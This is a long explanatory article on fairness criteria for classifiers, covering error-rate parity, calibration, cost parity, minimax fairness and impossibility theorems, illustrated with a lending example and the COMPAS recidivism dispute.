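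Corbett-Davies and Goel counter the argument about incentives with a related point, that a developer can sometimes meet the criterion by using worse information. In the records from Broward County, they made the risk estimates for black defendants less precise by pooling people at low and high risk and giving them the average. The false positive rates became equal when the estimates for black defendants were barely better than chance, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.57.

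This shows that unequal error rates need not come from unequal information, since the lender's score ranks both groups equally well. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the criteria reward better data. The lender could cut group 1's TPR to 39.0% by blurring that group's scores in the same way, but it would lose about 106 in profit on good loans, compared with a loss of 59 from extending credit to group 2. Whether the incentive works depends on what information is worth to the decision maker, and a court would not lose profits by blurring its scores.

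Comparing repayment rates doesn't avoid infra-marginality either. Investigators often suspect discrimination when minority borrowers repay at higher rates than others, since this suggests the lender held minority applicants to a higher standard. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, point out that repayment rates can differ without discrimination if the groups' risks are distributed differently. They developed a test that estimates the thresholds and the risk distributions together, and applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina, where they found that comparing success rates alone could give misleading results.

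### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

Philosophers disagree about how far these objections undermine the criteria. Long (2021), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, argues that equal false positive rates are not a measure of fairness. In Long's cases a positive prediction is a burden, so the lending equivalent of a false positive is refusing someone who would repay.

In one argument, Long considers two sections of a class graded by the same standard. Error rates may differ between the sections because the students differ. But a student has no reason to prefer the section with the lower rate, since the same work would get the same grade in either. Likewise, an applicant in group 2 who scores 0.5 would gain nothing by belonging to group 1, where the lender also refuses people with that score.

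This undercuts the idea that people in group 2 who would repay have a 39% "chance" of a loan. The lender accepts all of them who score 0.8 and rejects the rest, so 39% is the share who score 0.8, not the chance that any one applicant gets a loan. Long also objects that the criterion recommends implausible changes. For example, the lender could satisfy equal opportunity by refusing 170 people in group 1 who would repay, which would do nothing for group 2. Long rejects the appeal to "equality of opportunity" as well. The phrase has another natural meaning, on which applicants with equal scores already have equal opportunities.

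The argument about the two sections works only if the score is a fair summary of each person. If managers underrate people in group 2, or the lender has neglected to collect information that would identify that group's good borrowers, an applicant's low score may result from being in group 2, in which case belonging to the other group would have made a difference.

*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) defends an equal ratio of false positive rate to false negative rate between groups, rather than equal error rates as such. The ratio reflects how a decision maker weighs the two kinds of error. Airport security searches many innocent people to avoid missing one terrorist, whereas criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting an innocent one. If juries required proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict white defendants but only a balance of probabilities to convict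 black defendants, that would plainly be discrimination. Error ratios that differ between groups look like the result of such a double standard.

In the lending example, the false negative rate is 1.3 times the false positive rate in group 1 and 9 times in group 2. These ratios make the lender seem far more willing to turn away good borrowers from group 2, although it used the same threshold for both groups. Hellman concedes this point, citing Corbett-Davies and Goel. The ratios should match among people about whom the decision maker has equally strong evidence, but overall rates mix people with strong and weak evidence against them.

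Hellman therefore treats unequal ratios as a warning sign, especially when the group that does worse has suffered discrimination in the past. Unequal ratios give the decision maker a reason to spend more on checking the records, and to ask whether accurate records reflect an earlier wrong. Suppose that leaving school early predicts reoffending, and that many black defendants left early because their schools were bad. A court that takes early leaving into account treats these defendants worse because others treated them badly before, which Hellman calls compounding injustice.

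Long and Hellman agree that unequal error rates alone do not make a classifier unfair, but they disagree about whether the rates are useful evidence. The two scenarios of Hardt and colleagues support Hellman's cautious position, since statistics that cannot settle whether a classifier is unfair can still give someone a reason to investigate. But Hellman accepts that the imbalance results from different base rates, which would already be a reason to check the records. The error rates add a count of the people affected by the difference.

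Other philosophers have taken both sides, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*. Brian Hedden holds that calibration within groups is the only statistical criterion that fairness requires. Babic and Johnson King treat unequal error ratios as initial evidence that a decision maker does not care equally about the groups. Lazar and Stone hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and the developer could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. On their view, the lender's gap would matter less than whether better data on group 2 were available at a reasonable price.

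Hellman recommends better predictions too, and would allow race to determine which other features a model uses. Unstable housing, for example, might predict reoffending for one race but not for another. Hellman also proposes making the errors less harmful, an idea from the legal scholar Sandra Mayson. If a high-risk rating led to support instead of jail, a higher false positive rate among black defendants would be less of a concern.

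## Equal costs of error

Equalized odds compares each kind of error separately. Cost parity gives each kind a cost, adds them up, and requires the average cost per person to be the same in every group. For group a, the average is:

cost(a) = c_FP × P(Ŷ = 1, Y = 0 | A = a) + c_FN × P(Ŷ = 0, Y = 1 | A = a)

Here c_FP is the cost of a false positive and c_FN the cost of a false negative. Both probabilities are shares of the whole group. At the lender's threshold of 0.6, 10% of group 1 are false positives and 19% are false negatives. In group 2, the shares are 4% and 25%.

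### One formula, several criteria

Different costs produce different criteria. If both errors cost 1, the formula gives the overall error rate, and the requirement is accuracy parity. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out that a perfect classifier satisfies accuracy parity even when base rates differ. If only false positives have a cost, the formula gives the share of each group that the classifier wrongly selects. Amsterdam chose this measure for a classifier that flagged welfare applications for investigation. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that demographic parity fits the same scheme if every refusal has the same cost, whether or not the applicant would have repaid.

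The denominator of the false negative rate is the number of people who would repay, not the size of the whole group. If the lender refused half of the people who would repay in each group, the false negative rates would be equal, but the lender would wrongly refuse 29.5% of everyone in group 1 and 20.5% of everyone in group 2.

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, use the term "disparate mistreatment" for any difference between groups in how often a classifier is wrong. They list five rates that one could compare. For the lender, these are:

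| Rate | Errors as a share of | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate | everyone | 29.0% | 29.0% |
| False positive rate | people who would default | 24.4% | 6.8% |
| False negative rate | people who would repay | 32.2% | 61.0% |
| False discovery rate | people accepted | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| False omission rate | people refused | 38.0% | 31.3% |

Two of the rates are equal across the groups, and which group the lender serves worse depends on which of the other three is used. Zafar and colleagues would choose by context, and suggest equal false negative rates (equal opportunity) for loans and equal false positive rates for decisions about jailing defendants before trial. They suggest equal false discovery rates when acting on a positive prediction is expensive, as with some medical treatments. The false discovery rate is 1 − PPV, so equalizing it amounts to predictive parity.

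### What the equal error rate hides

The lender's error rate is exactly 29% in both groups because they contain the same number of hard cases. In each group, 300 applicants score 0.5, and the lender misjudges half of them whatever it does. The other 700 score 0.2 or 0.8, and it misjudges a fifth of them.

The kinds of error differ between the groups. In group 1, most of the 700 score 0.8, where an error is a loan that ends in default. In group 2, most score 0.2, where an error is a refusal to someone who would have repaid. Overall, the lender refuses 190 people in group 1 who would repay and lends to 100 who default, compared with 250 and 40 in group 2. These decisions violate treatment equality, a criterion listed in *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*. Treatment equality requires the same ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group, and here the ratios are 0.53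 and 0.16.

Accuracy parity can hold even when a lender openly discriminates. Suppose the lender accepted everyone in group 1 with a score of 0.5 and rejected everyone in group 2 with the same score. It would lend to 93.2% of the people in group 1 who would repay, but only 39.0% of those in group 2. Its error rate would still be 29% in both groups, because lending and refusing are equally likely to be mistakes at a score of 0.5.

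### Whose costs count

The two groups have the same number of errors, so which group does worse depends only on which type of error costs more. With the lender's own costs, 1.5 for a default and 1 for a wrongful refusal, the average cost is 0.34 in group 1 and 0.31 in group 2, so group 1 appears to do worse. If a default instead costs 1 and a wrongful refusal costs 2, the averages are 0.48 and 0.54, and group 2 does worse.

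The lender's costs are also a poor guide to how its decisions affect applicants. To raise group 2's average cost from 0.31 to 0.34, the lender could either accept 120 of that group's applicants who score 0.5 or refuse 60 who score 0.8, 48 of whom would have repaid. Either change satisfies cost parity, even though the first gives loans to more people and the second to fewer.

In criminal justice, people disagree about which error is worse. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to identify a future reoffender costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as wrongly labelling someone high-risk. Zafar and colleagues instead apply the principle behind criminal trials, that punishing an innocent person is the worse mistake. The two positions differ in whether they give most weight to future victims or to the person the court might wrongly punish.

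In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) propose assessing how decisions affect the decision maker separately from how they affect the people being decided about, and judging fairness by the effects on those people. They would also let the same error count as more harmful in some groups than in others. For example, being refused a loan may do more harm to someone from a poor community with few other sources of credit.

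Costs of error leave out the benefits of correct decisions. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022) assigns a value to all four combinations of decision and outcome, and compares the average value that each group receives. Suppose a loan is worth 1 to a borrower who repays and −1 to one who defaults, and a refusal is worth 0. Each error then leaves the applicant worse off by 1 than the right decision would, so the average cost of errors is 0.29 in both groups. But the average benefit is 0.30 in group 1 and 0.12 in group 2, and this difference of 0.18 equals the difference in base rates. Cost parity accepts that difference, whereas equal benefit would require the lender to compensate for it. The choice is much the same as that between "what you see is what you get" and "we're all equal".

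*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that marginalised groups now bear the costs of poor classification, and that legal liability should shift these costs to the companies that supply the models or, in some cases, to decision makers. If our lender had to pay 1 for each wrongful refusal on top of its lost profit, its best threshold would fall from 0.6 to 1.5 / 3.5, or about 0.43, and it would lend to everyone who scores 0.5. However, the selective labels problem would make such liability hard to enforce in lending.

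### Equal costs with calibrated scores

A lender may also want its scores to be calibrated, so that a score of 0.8 means the same thing in both groups. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, worked out how far calibration is compatible with equal costs.

Generalized error rates measure errors in the scores, before anyone applies a threshold. The generalized false positive rate is the average score among people who lack the outcome, and the generalized false negative rate is the average of 1 minus the score among people who have it. For example, if the outcome is repaying a loan, a person who would repay and scores 0.8 counts as 0.2 of a false negative.

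Calibration ties the two rates together. Among people with score s, a share 1 − s would default and each adds s to the false positives. A share s would repay and each adds 1 − s to the false negatives. Both totals are s(1 − s) per person, so they remain equal when we add up all the scores. If μ is the group's base rate, then:

(1 − μ) × generalized FPR = μ × generalized FNR

Within a group, the false positive and false negative rates of calibrated scores can only rise or fall in proportion. Calibrated scores may still match one weighted sum of these rates between groups, such as the false negative rate alone or a mixture of both. Pleiss and colleagues prove that if base rates differ, the scores can match two different weighted sums only if they predict perfectly.

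To match one sum, they start with the best calibrated scores available for each group and make the better-served group's scores worse. A lottery picks a share α of that group, and everyone it picks gets the group's base rate as their score. The scores stay calibrated, because a random sample of the group repays at the base rate. The required share is:

α = (cost in the worse-served group − cost in the better-served group) / (cost if everyone in the better-served group got the base rate − cost in the better-served group)

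If α is above 1, the constraint is impossible to meet. This happens in the lending example, where the generalized false negative rate is 31.7% in group 1 and 45.6% in group 2. Even giving everyone in group 1 a score of 0.59 would raise that group's rate only to 41%. Equal generalized false positive rates are impossible for the same reason, with the groups reversed.

A mixture of the two error rates can work. If the false negative rate is weighted three times as heavily as the false positive rate, α is 67%. But everyone the lottery picked would get a score of 0.59, just below the lender's threshold, and be refused. Group 1 would get about 163 loans instead of 500, while group 2 would still get 200. The costs measured on the scores would be equal, but the decisions would be far worse for group 1 and no better for group 2.

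Pleiss and colleagues were themselves troubled by the method because it achieves equality only by making predictions worse for one group, and does so by choosing people at random and ignoring what is known about them. A different method might spread the burden more evenly within the group, but they prove that none could meet both requirements with fewer errors.

Their tests on real data support this. When they equalized false negative rates between men and women in predictions of income, the gap in false positive rates grew. With COMPAS scores, equal false positive rates were impossible, because they would have required scores for white defendants that were worse than giving each of them the base rate. Only a test on heart disease had little extra cost, because the two groups, middle-aged and older adults, already had almost equal costs. That test counted a missed case as three times as bad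 as a false alarm. They advise practitioners to choose between calibration and equal error rates, or to collect better data on the group with the higher cost.

### Helping the worst-off group instead

Minimax group fairness does not require equality at all. It looks for the classifier whose highest group cost is as low as possible:

minimize over classifiers h: the maximum over groups a of cost_a(h)

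*Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) adds that the classifier must be Pareto efficient, so that no available alternative is better for one group without being worse for another. The paper calls this "no unnecessary harm". If an efficient classifier with equal costs exists, it is also a minimax solution.

No group has a higher error rate under the minimax classifier than under a classifier that equalizes error rates. If some classifier has an error rate of e in every group, the minimax classifier's highest group error rate is at most e, because it minimizes that rate. Every group's error rate is therefore at most e.

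Minimax does not specify whose costs to count, and the choice can change the solution. With the lender's own costs, minimax changes nothing in the example, because the threshold of 0.6 already gives each group its lowest possible cost (0.34 for group 1). With a cost of 2 for a wrongful refusal and 1 for a default, the solution is to lend to everyone in either group who scores 0.5 or 0.8. This lowers the groups' average costs from 0.48 and 0.54 to 0.33 and 0.39, and the lender's profit from 350 to 200.

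In this example the lender can do its best for each group separately. Minimax training matters more when groups have to share a model that is too simple to suit them all, since ordinary training then favours the largest group. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, treat the training as a game between a learner and a regulator:

1. The regulator gives each group a weight equal to its share of the data.
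2. The learner trains a model to minimize the weighted sum of the groups' error rates.
3. The regulator multiplies each group's weight by exp(η × the group's error rate), where η sets the size of the step. Groups with more errors gain weight relative to the others.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 for many rounds. The result is a randomised classifier that picks one of the models from all the rounds at random.

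With K groups, ln K / (2ε²) rounds bring the highest group error rate within ε of the best possible. For two groups and an ε of 0.01, that is about 3,500 rounds. The guarantee assumes the learner finds the best model in every round, which is realistic for linear regression but not for most classifiers. For those, the method is only a reasonable approximation. The groups can overlap, and the finished model does not need group membership as an input.

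Diana and colleagues compared minimax with a method that equalizes error rates, using the COMPAS data and groups defined by race and sex. Under minimax, the highest group error rate was about 32.5% and the lowest 29.5%. The equalizing method gave every group an error rate between 38% and 39%, so even the group with the most errors did better under minimax. These error rates were measured on the training data.

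Minimax can still reduce accuracy for everyone else. Martinez and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care for eight groups, defined by age, ethnicity and whether the patient survived. An ordinary model was correct for 89.5% of patients overall but only 19.0% in its worst group. The minimax model raised the worst group's accuracy to 72.6%, but overall accuracy fell to 76.2%. Diana and colleagues offer a compromise that minimizes overall error while keeping every group's error below a chosen limit. Anyone who cares about only one kind of error also needs such a limit, because a lender can bring every group's false positive rate to zero by refusing every applicant.

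With more than two groups, minimax solutions may differ greatly in how they treat the groups that don't have the highest error rate. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) chooses among these solutions by minimizing the second-highest error rate, then the third-highest, and so on.

Some groups' outcomes are less predictable than others'. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, therefore object to comparing the groups' errors directly. They instead measure what share of the possible improvement over a simple baseline each group gets, and maximize the smallest share. In one test they predicted workers' incomes in North Dakota from age, which was about ten times as informative for non-white workers as for white workers. A variant of minimax, which compares each group's error with the lowest that group could have, gave non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement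 but made predictions for white workers worse than the baseline. Their method gave both groups 57% of their possible improvement. Of 400 such comparisons across the American states, only 27% had groups with roughly equal room for improvement.

Their measure also has a drawback. If the available data barely predict a group's outcomes, that group can receive its full share of the possible improvement and still suffer many more errors than other groups. Minimax would at least show that this group needs better data.

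Other work from 2026 compares minimax with equality for costs borne by applicants. In the lending model that Valdrighi and colleagues use, minimax never lowers a group's acceptance rate, but equality can lower the better-off group's. Gupta and colleagues tested both aims on German credit records, using a separate threshold for each sex and assumed values for each result. The lender could keep about 98% of its maximum profit when the aim was to help the worse-off group, but less than 75% when the benefits had to be exactly equal.

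## Why the criteria conflict

Error rates start from what people would do and measure how the classifier treats them. A lender has to reason in the other direction, because it sees a score and must judge what the applicant will do. Predictive parity compares groups in this direction. It requires the people a classifier selects to have the outcome equally often in every group. For two groups:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 1) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 2)

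In lending, this means that borrowers in both groups repay at the same rate. Calibration within groups is a similar requirement for scores. In each group, a share s of the people with score s must have the outcome. The argument for this criterion is that a score should be equally good evidence whoever receives it. If a score of 0.8 meant a 90% chance of repayment in one group and 70% in the other, a lender would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently.

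Calibration and predictive parity can each hold without the other. The lender's calibrated scores give unequal PPVs at a threshold of 0.4. Now suppose the lender raised every score of 0.8 in group 2 to 0.95. The same people would get loans and both PPVs would still be 80%, but group 2's scores would overstate the chance of repayment. Predictive parity also covers only the people who get loans.

Chouldechova uses a weaker form of calibration, in which people with the same score must have the outcome at the same rate in every group, but that rate need not equal the score. This version suits COMPAS, whose scores run from 1 to 10 and are not probabilities.

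### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS scores defendants using a questionnaire that covers topics such as earlier arrests, work and housing, but not race. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the reporters obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, then searched public records for new arrests within two years. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend, so a false positive is a defendant who received such a score but had no new arrest on record in those two years.

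| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested, rated medium or high | 1,369 | 505 |
| Not rearrested, rated medium or high | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, rated low | 532 | 461 |
| Not rearrested, rated low | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| PPV | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Both kinds of error favoured white defendants. They had a lower false positive rate than black defendants, and those who reoffended were far more likely than black reoffenders to have received a low rating.

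Northpointe (now Equivant) objected that these statistics ignore the groups' different base rates (*Response to ProPublica*). It pointed instead to the two groups' PPVs, which are close. Other researchers found that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended about equally often. Chouldechova found that predictive parity roughly held at any cutoff of 4 or above, and that the gaps in error rates persisted across the cutoffs.

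The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the principle of treating like cases alike does not settle the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe. ProPublica compared people who later behaved alike, while Northpointe compared people whom COMPAS had rated alike.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that a mistake in how ProPublica selected cases raised the overall reoffending rate in the data from 36.2% to 45.1%. The base rates and PPVs in the table are therefore unreliable, but the mistake has little effect on the error rates that ProPublica complained about.

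### Predictive parity and equal error rates

Chouldechova showed that the two sides were asking for things that no realistic classifier could deliver together. In a group of N people with base rate p, the number of true positives is p × N × TPR and the number of false positives is (1 − p) × N × FPR. The ratio of false to true positives is also (1 − PPV) / PPV, by the definition of PPV. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal and rearranging gives:

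FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

The lender's results at a threshold of 0.6 fit the identity:

- group 1: 0.59 / 0.41 × 0.2 / 0.8 × 67.8% = 24.4%
- group 2: 0.41 / 0.59 × 0.2 / 0.8 × 39.0% = 6.8%

If the PPVs are equal, the middle factor is the same for both groups. If the TPRs are equal too, only the first factor can differ, and it is 1.44 for group 1 and 0.69 for group 2. Group 1's false positive rate must then be 2.07 times group 2's.

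A classifier that selects some people who have the outcome can have equal PPVs, FPRs and TPRs across groups only if the base rates are equal or there are no false positives. The second exception is slightly broader than perfect prediction, which is how researchers usually describe it, because it allows false negatives. For example, a lender that accepted only people who were certain to repay would have a PPV of 100% and an FPR of zero in both groups. It could equalize the TPRs at 50% by turning away half of the good borrowers in each group.

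For COMPAS, the odds of reoffending, p / (1 − p), were 1.06 for black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. If the PPVs had been exactly equal, the ratio of FPR to TPR would have been 1.63 times as high for black defendants. Equal PPVs therefore required some imbalance in error rates, but not the particular one that ProPublica found. COMPAS could have had equal false positive rates if it had flagged a much smaller share of black reoffenders than of white ones. Instead it flagged a larger share, 72% compared with 52%, and the false positive rate was 1.91 times as high for black defendants.

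Chouldechova also calculated how a gap in false positive rates between races affects sentences. Suppose judges add a fixed amount of time to the sentence of everyone rated as risky. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentences between the races is that added time multiplied by the gap. If the added time were 12 months, then by ProPublica's figures, black defendants who would not reoffend would serve an average of 2.6 months more than their white counterparts.

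### Calibration and equal average scores

A judge may see a risk score with no threshold applied. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, therefore proved a conflict between three properties of the scores themselves, which are calibration within groups, balance for the negative class and balance for the positive class. Pleiss and colleagues express balance for the negative class as equal generalized false positive rates, and balance for the positive class as equal generalized false negative rates.

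Let x be the average score among people who lack the outcome, and y the average among those who have it. The average score of the whole group is then (1 − p)x + py. If the scores are calibrated, this average must equal the base rate p, because a share s of the people at each score s have the outcome. Rearranging (1 − p)x + py = p gives:

x = p / (1 − p) × (1 − y)

For the lender, this equation becomes x = 1.44(1 − y) in group 1 and x = 0.69(1 − y) in group 2. The actual averages are x = 0.456 and y = 0.683 in group 1, and x = 0.317 and y = 0.544 in group 2. The two equations describe straight lines that meet only at x = 0 and y = 1. The balance conditions require both groups to have the same x and the same y, so both must be at that point, where everyone who would default scores 0 and everyone who would repay scores 1.

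If the base rates are equal, the two lines coincide and the groups can share any point on them. One way to satisfy all three conditions is to give everybody the base rate as their score, but then the scores don't help the lender tell applicants apart.

The proof does not depend on where the scores come from, so it also applies to a judge's own estimates. It holds even for someone who knows the exact chance of repayment for every combination of features. More informative features can bring the groups closer together, but they remove the conflict only when they make every outcome certain.

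The proof uses only what calibration implies about average scores, so a weaker condition leads to the same conflict. McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, shows that the conflict arises whenever the difference between the groups' average scores equals the difference between their base rates. A lender therefore cannot avoid it by giving up calibration at individual scores if each group's average score still matches its base rate.

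### Equal selection rates and equal error rates

Everyone a classifier selects is either a true or a false positive, so a group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. Under equalized odds, both groups have the same TPR and FPR. Subtracting one selection rate from the other, McNamara obtains:

gap in selection rates = gap in base rates × (TPR − FPR)

Suppose the lender had a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 22% in both groups. It would accept 44.4% of group 1 and 37.6% of group 2. The 6.8-point gap is the 18-point difference in repayment rates multiplied by 0.38, the difference between TPR and FPR. To satisfy demographic parity as well, the lender would need TPR = FPR. It would then accept people who would default as often as people who would repay, which is no better than choosing at random.

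The two criteria cannot both hold exactly, but equalized odds brings selection rates closer together. Under equalized odds, if a classifier is better than chance but imperfect, TPR − FPR is between 0 and 1, so the gap in selection rates is smaller than the gap in base rates. By contrast, the lender's single threshold produced a 30-point gap in selection rates from an 18-point gap in base rates.

The conflict between demographic parity and calibration is more limited because it applies to scores but not necessarily to decisions. A group's calibrated scores average to its base rate, so, as Kleinberg and colleagues note, groups with different base rates cannot have equal average scores. The lender can still achieve demographic parity in its decisions while keeping its scores calibrated, by using a different threshold for each group. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows that, for a score, any two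 of demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration conflict when base rates differ, except in special cases such as perfect prediction.

### What the theorems leave open

These results still allow several gaps to narrow at once. In the earlier example, new data split the 300 group 2 applicants at 0.5 into 150 at 0.8 and 150 at 0.2. With a single threshold of 0.6, the gap in true positive rates falls from 28.8 points to 0.5, the gap in false positive rates from 17.6 to 12.5, and the gap in selection rates from 30 to 15. The PPVs stay equal at 80%. The only new gap is in overall error rates, because group 2's falls to 20% while group 1's stays at 29%.

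Some combinations of criteria can still be met together. *Maximal Fairness* (2023) examined seven measures, including demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive parity, and lists twelve combinations that can hold together but to which none of the other measures can be added. Five of these contain three measures and seven contain two. The proofs of conflict also apply only to outcomes that either happen or do not. According to *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), the conflict need not arise when a model predicts a quantity, such as a person's income.

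The theorems above concern exact equality. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which scores that nearly satisfy all three conditions must be nearly perfect or come from groups with nearly equal base rates. How restrictive this is depends on the tolerance allowed. *The Pokémon Theorem* shows that, for calibrated scores, the gap in base rates multiplied by the average distance between score and outcome in either group is at most a weighted average of the two balance gaps. For the lender, this product is 0.18 × 0.374, or about 0.067, so with scores of that quality at least one balance gap must be 6.7 points or more. Both of the lender's balance gaps are 13.9 points.

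Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that practitioners seldom need exact equality and would often accept differences of 2, 5 or even 10 points. They first considered false positive rates, false negative rates and overall accuracy. If each may differ by up to γ between the groups, and the base rates differ by Δ, the share of all possible pairs of error rates that can meet the three limits is:

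4γ/Δ − 4γ²/Δ²

With a tolerance of 5 points and the lender's base rates, this is 80%. The figure is less encouraging than it looks because it includes useless classifiers. For example, a classifier that tosses a coin for every applicant gives both groups the same error rates and accuracy.

Bell and colleagues then replaced accuracy with PPV and counted solutions by computer on a grid of whole percentages. Across all pairs of base rates, they found 3,640 solutions with exact equality and 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. Solutions were most common when both base rates were near 50%. With a tolerance of 5 points, many remained for groups whose base rates differed by less than 20 points.

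The lending example falls within that range, and the lender can in fact keep all three gaps within 5 points:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 300 | 240 |
| TPR | 40.7% | 43.9% |
| FPR | 14.6% | 10.2% |
| PPV | 80.0% | 75.0% |

To meet the criteria, the lender approves 40 of the group 2 applicants who score 0.5 and uses a lottery to refuse 200 of the 500 group 1 applicants who score 0.8. The theorems allow this solution, but it reduces the lender's profit from 350 to 240 and denies loans to 160 people who would have repaid.

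Bell and colleagues tested on five real datasets whether any set of k people would satisfy the limits without lowering the PPV, which they capped at 70%. For predicting loan defaults in Taiwan, where the base rates were 20.9% for women and 24.2% for men, such a set existed for every k they tried. For diabetes in Bangladesh, where the base rates were 90.1% for women and 44.8% for men, it existed only when k was between 5% and 10% of the sample. They found none for an exam in Ukrainian, even though the base rates, 4.3% and 10.7%, differed by only 6.4 points. Dividing people by both race and sex makes solutions rarer, because base rates then differ at least as much as they do for either attribute alone.

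However, the search selected sets of people using their known outcomes, so it showed that a solution is arithmetically possible, but not that a model could find one from the features. Jiang and Dobriban (2025) make this criticism in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* and offer a method that starts from a trained model. For each group, they calculate which pairs of TPR and FPR the model's scores can achieve, allowing random choices between thresholds. They then search these pairs for the most accurate combination that keeps every chosen gap within a limit, and randomise some decisions to achieve it.

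They tested it on the COMPAS data and on ACSIncome, a set of American census records for predicting income, with five groups. The limit was 5 points for the first four gaps in this table, which gives averages over 50 runs:

| | COMPAS, before | COMPAS, after | ACSIncome, before | ACSIncome, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68% | 61% | 79% | 69% |
| Gap in selection rate | 28 points | 5 | 25 points | 5 |
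| Gap in TPR | 27 | 3 | 24 | 5 |
| Gap in FPR | 19 | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| Gap in PPV | 7 | 7 | 23 | 7 |
| Gap in false omission rate | 3 | 15 | 8 | 23 |

The method came close to meeting all four limits, though the PPV gaps were slightly too large on average. Accuracy fell by 7 to 10 points. That is a large loss for COMPAS, since predicting that nobody will reoffend would be right for about 55% of the defendants in ProPublica's data. A better search would not have helped much, because even a version that tuned its decisions on the test data reached only 62% and 69% accuracy.

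The last row shows that some of the conflict shifted to false omission rates, where the gap grew on both datasets. When Jiang and Dobriban limited that gap to 10 points on ACSIncome, along with the gaps in TPR and PPV, accuracy fell from 78% to 57%. The gap in selection rates doubled to 48 points, and the gap in false positive rates rose from 9 to 57 points.

Another approach is to weaken a criterion instead of tolerating small violations of it. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes a weaker form of calibration called Spanning. Every calibrated score satisfies Spanning, but Spanning can hold together with equalized odds in realistic cases.

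### Hedden's coins

If fairness required every one of these criteria, the theorems would mean that almost any prediction is unfair to somebody. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, draws a different conclusion, that most of the criteria are not requirements of fairness in the first place. The argument has three premises:

1. If a perfectly fair algorithm can violate a criterion, then fairness does not require that criterion.
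2. An algorithm that predicts coin tosses from the coins' known biases is perfectly fair.
3. That algorithm can violate every criterion on a list of eleven except calibration within groups.

The list includes demographic parity, equal false positive and false negative rates, predictive parity, equal overall error rates and the two balance conditions. For the second premise, Hedden imagines giving each person a random coin labelled with its chance of landing heads, then randomly assigning each person to room A or room B. The algorithm uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It does not use the room assignments. It uses exactly the right information, and no other method could be expected to predict as well.

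For the third premise, suppose 12 people in room A have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as labelled, each room has 10 heads among 20 people.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
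| PPV | 75% | 60% |
| Overall error rate | 20% | 40% |
| Average score among heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score among tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The rates differ even though the base rates are equal, so equal base rates do not guarantee equal results on these measures. The cause is infra-marginality, since room B has more coins whose chance of heads is close to 0.5. Predictive parity fails along with equality of error rates, so the argument counts against Northpointe's defence of COMPAS as well as ProPublica's criticism.

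Calibration holds in Hedden's example because the labels are accurate. Holding in one example does not make it a requirement of fairness, so Hedden gives a separate reason for requiring it. If the same score supported different conclusions in different groups, using it would seem to treat people differently because of their group. Hedden does not think calibration is enough for fairness, and accepts that violations of the other criteria can be evidence of unfairness.

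The low stakes of coin tosses do not weaken the example, because attaching prizes to the predictions would not make the algorithm unfair to either room. A more serious objection is that people get their coins by chance, whereas their circumstances in life may result from injustice. Hedden answers with a second case, in which a calibrated algorithm scores real people on features they may have acquired unjustly. If we divide these people between two rooms at random, the criteria can fail again, even though the algorithm treats nobody unfairly on the basis of their room.

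Both cases depend on the random assignment, which ensures that being in a room has no effect on anyone's features. Race, by contrast, affects people's schooling, income and contact with the police. Hedden acknowledges this and replies that one counterexample is enough to refute a claim about all cases. That is correct, but these cases cannot refute the narrower claim that fairness requires equal error rates when group membership has itself shaped the features.

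Published replies focus on the same difference between coins and people. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a paper arguing that morally different types of prediction call for different fairness constraints. One difference is that a coin's label describes that coin, whereas a defendant's score is based on how other people with similar records behaved. In *Is calibration a fairness requirement*, Loi and Heitz (2021) object to generalising from examples at all, because fairness may require calibration in one case and not in another. Their objection applies equally to examples that seem to show fairness requires equal error rates.

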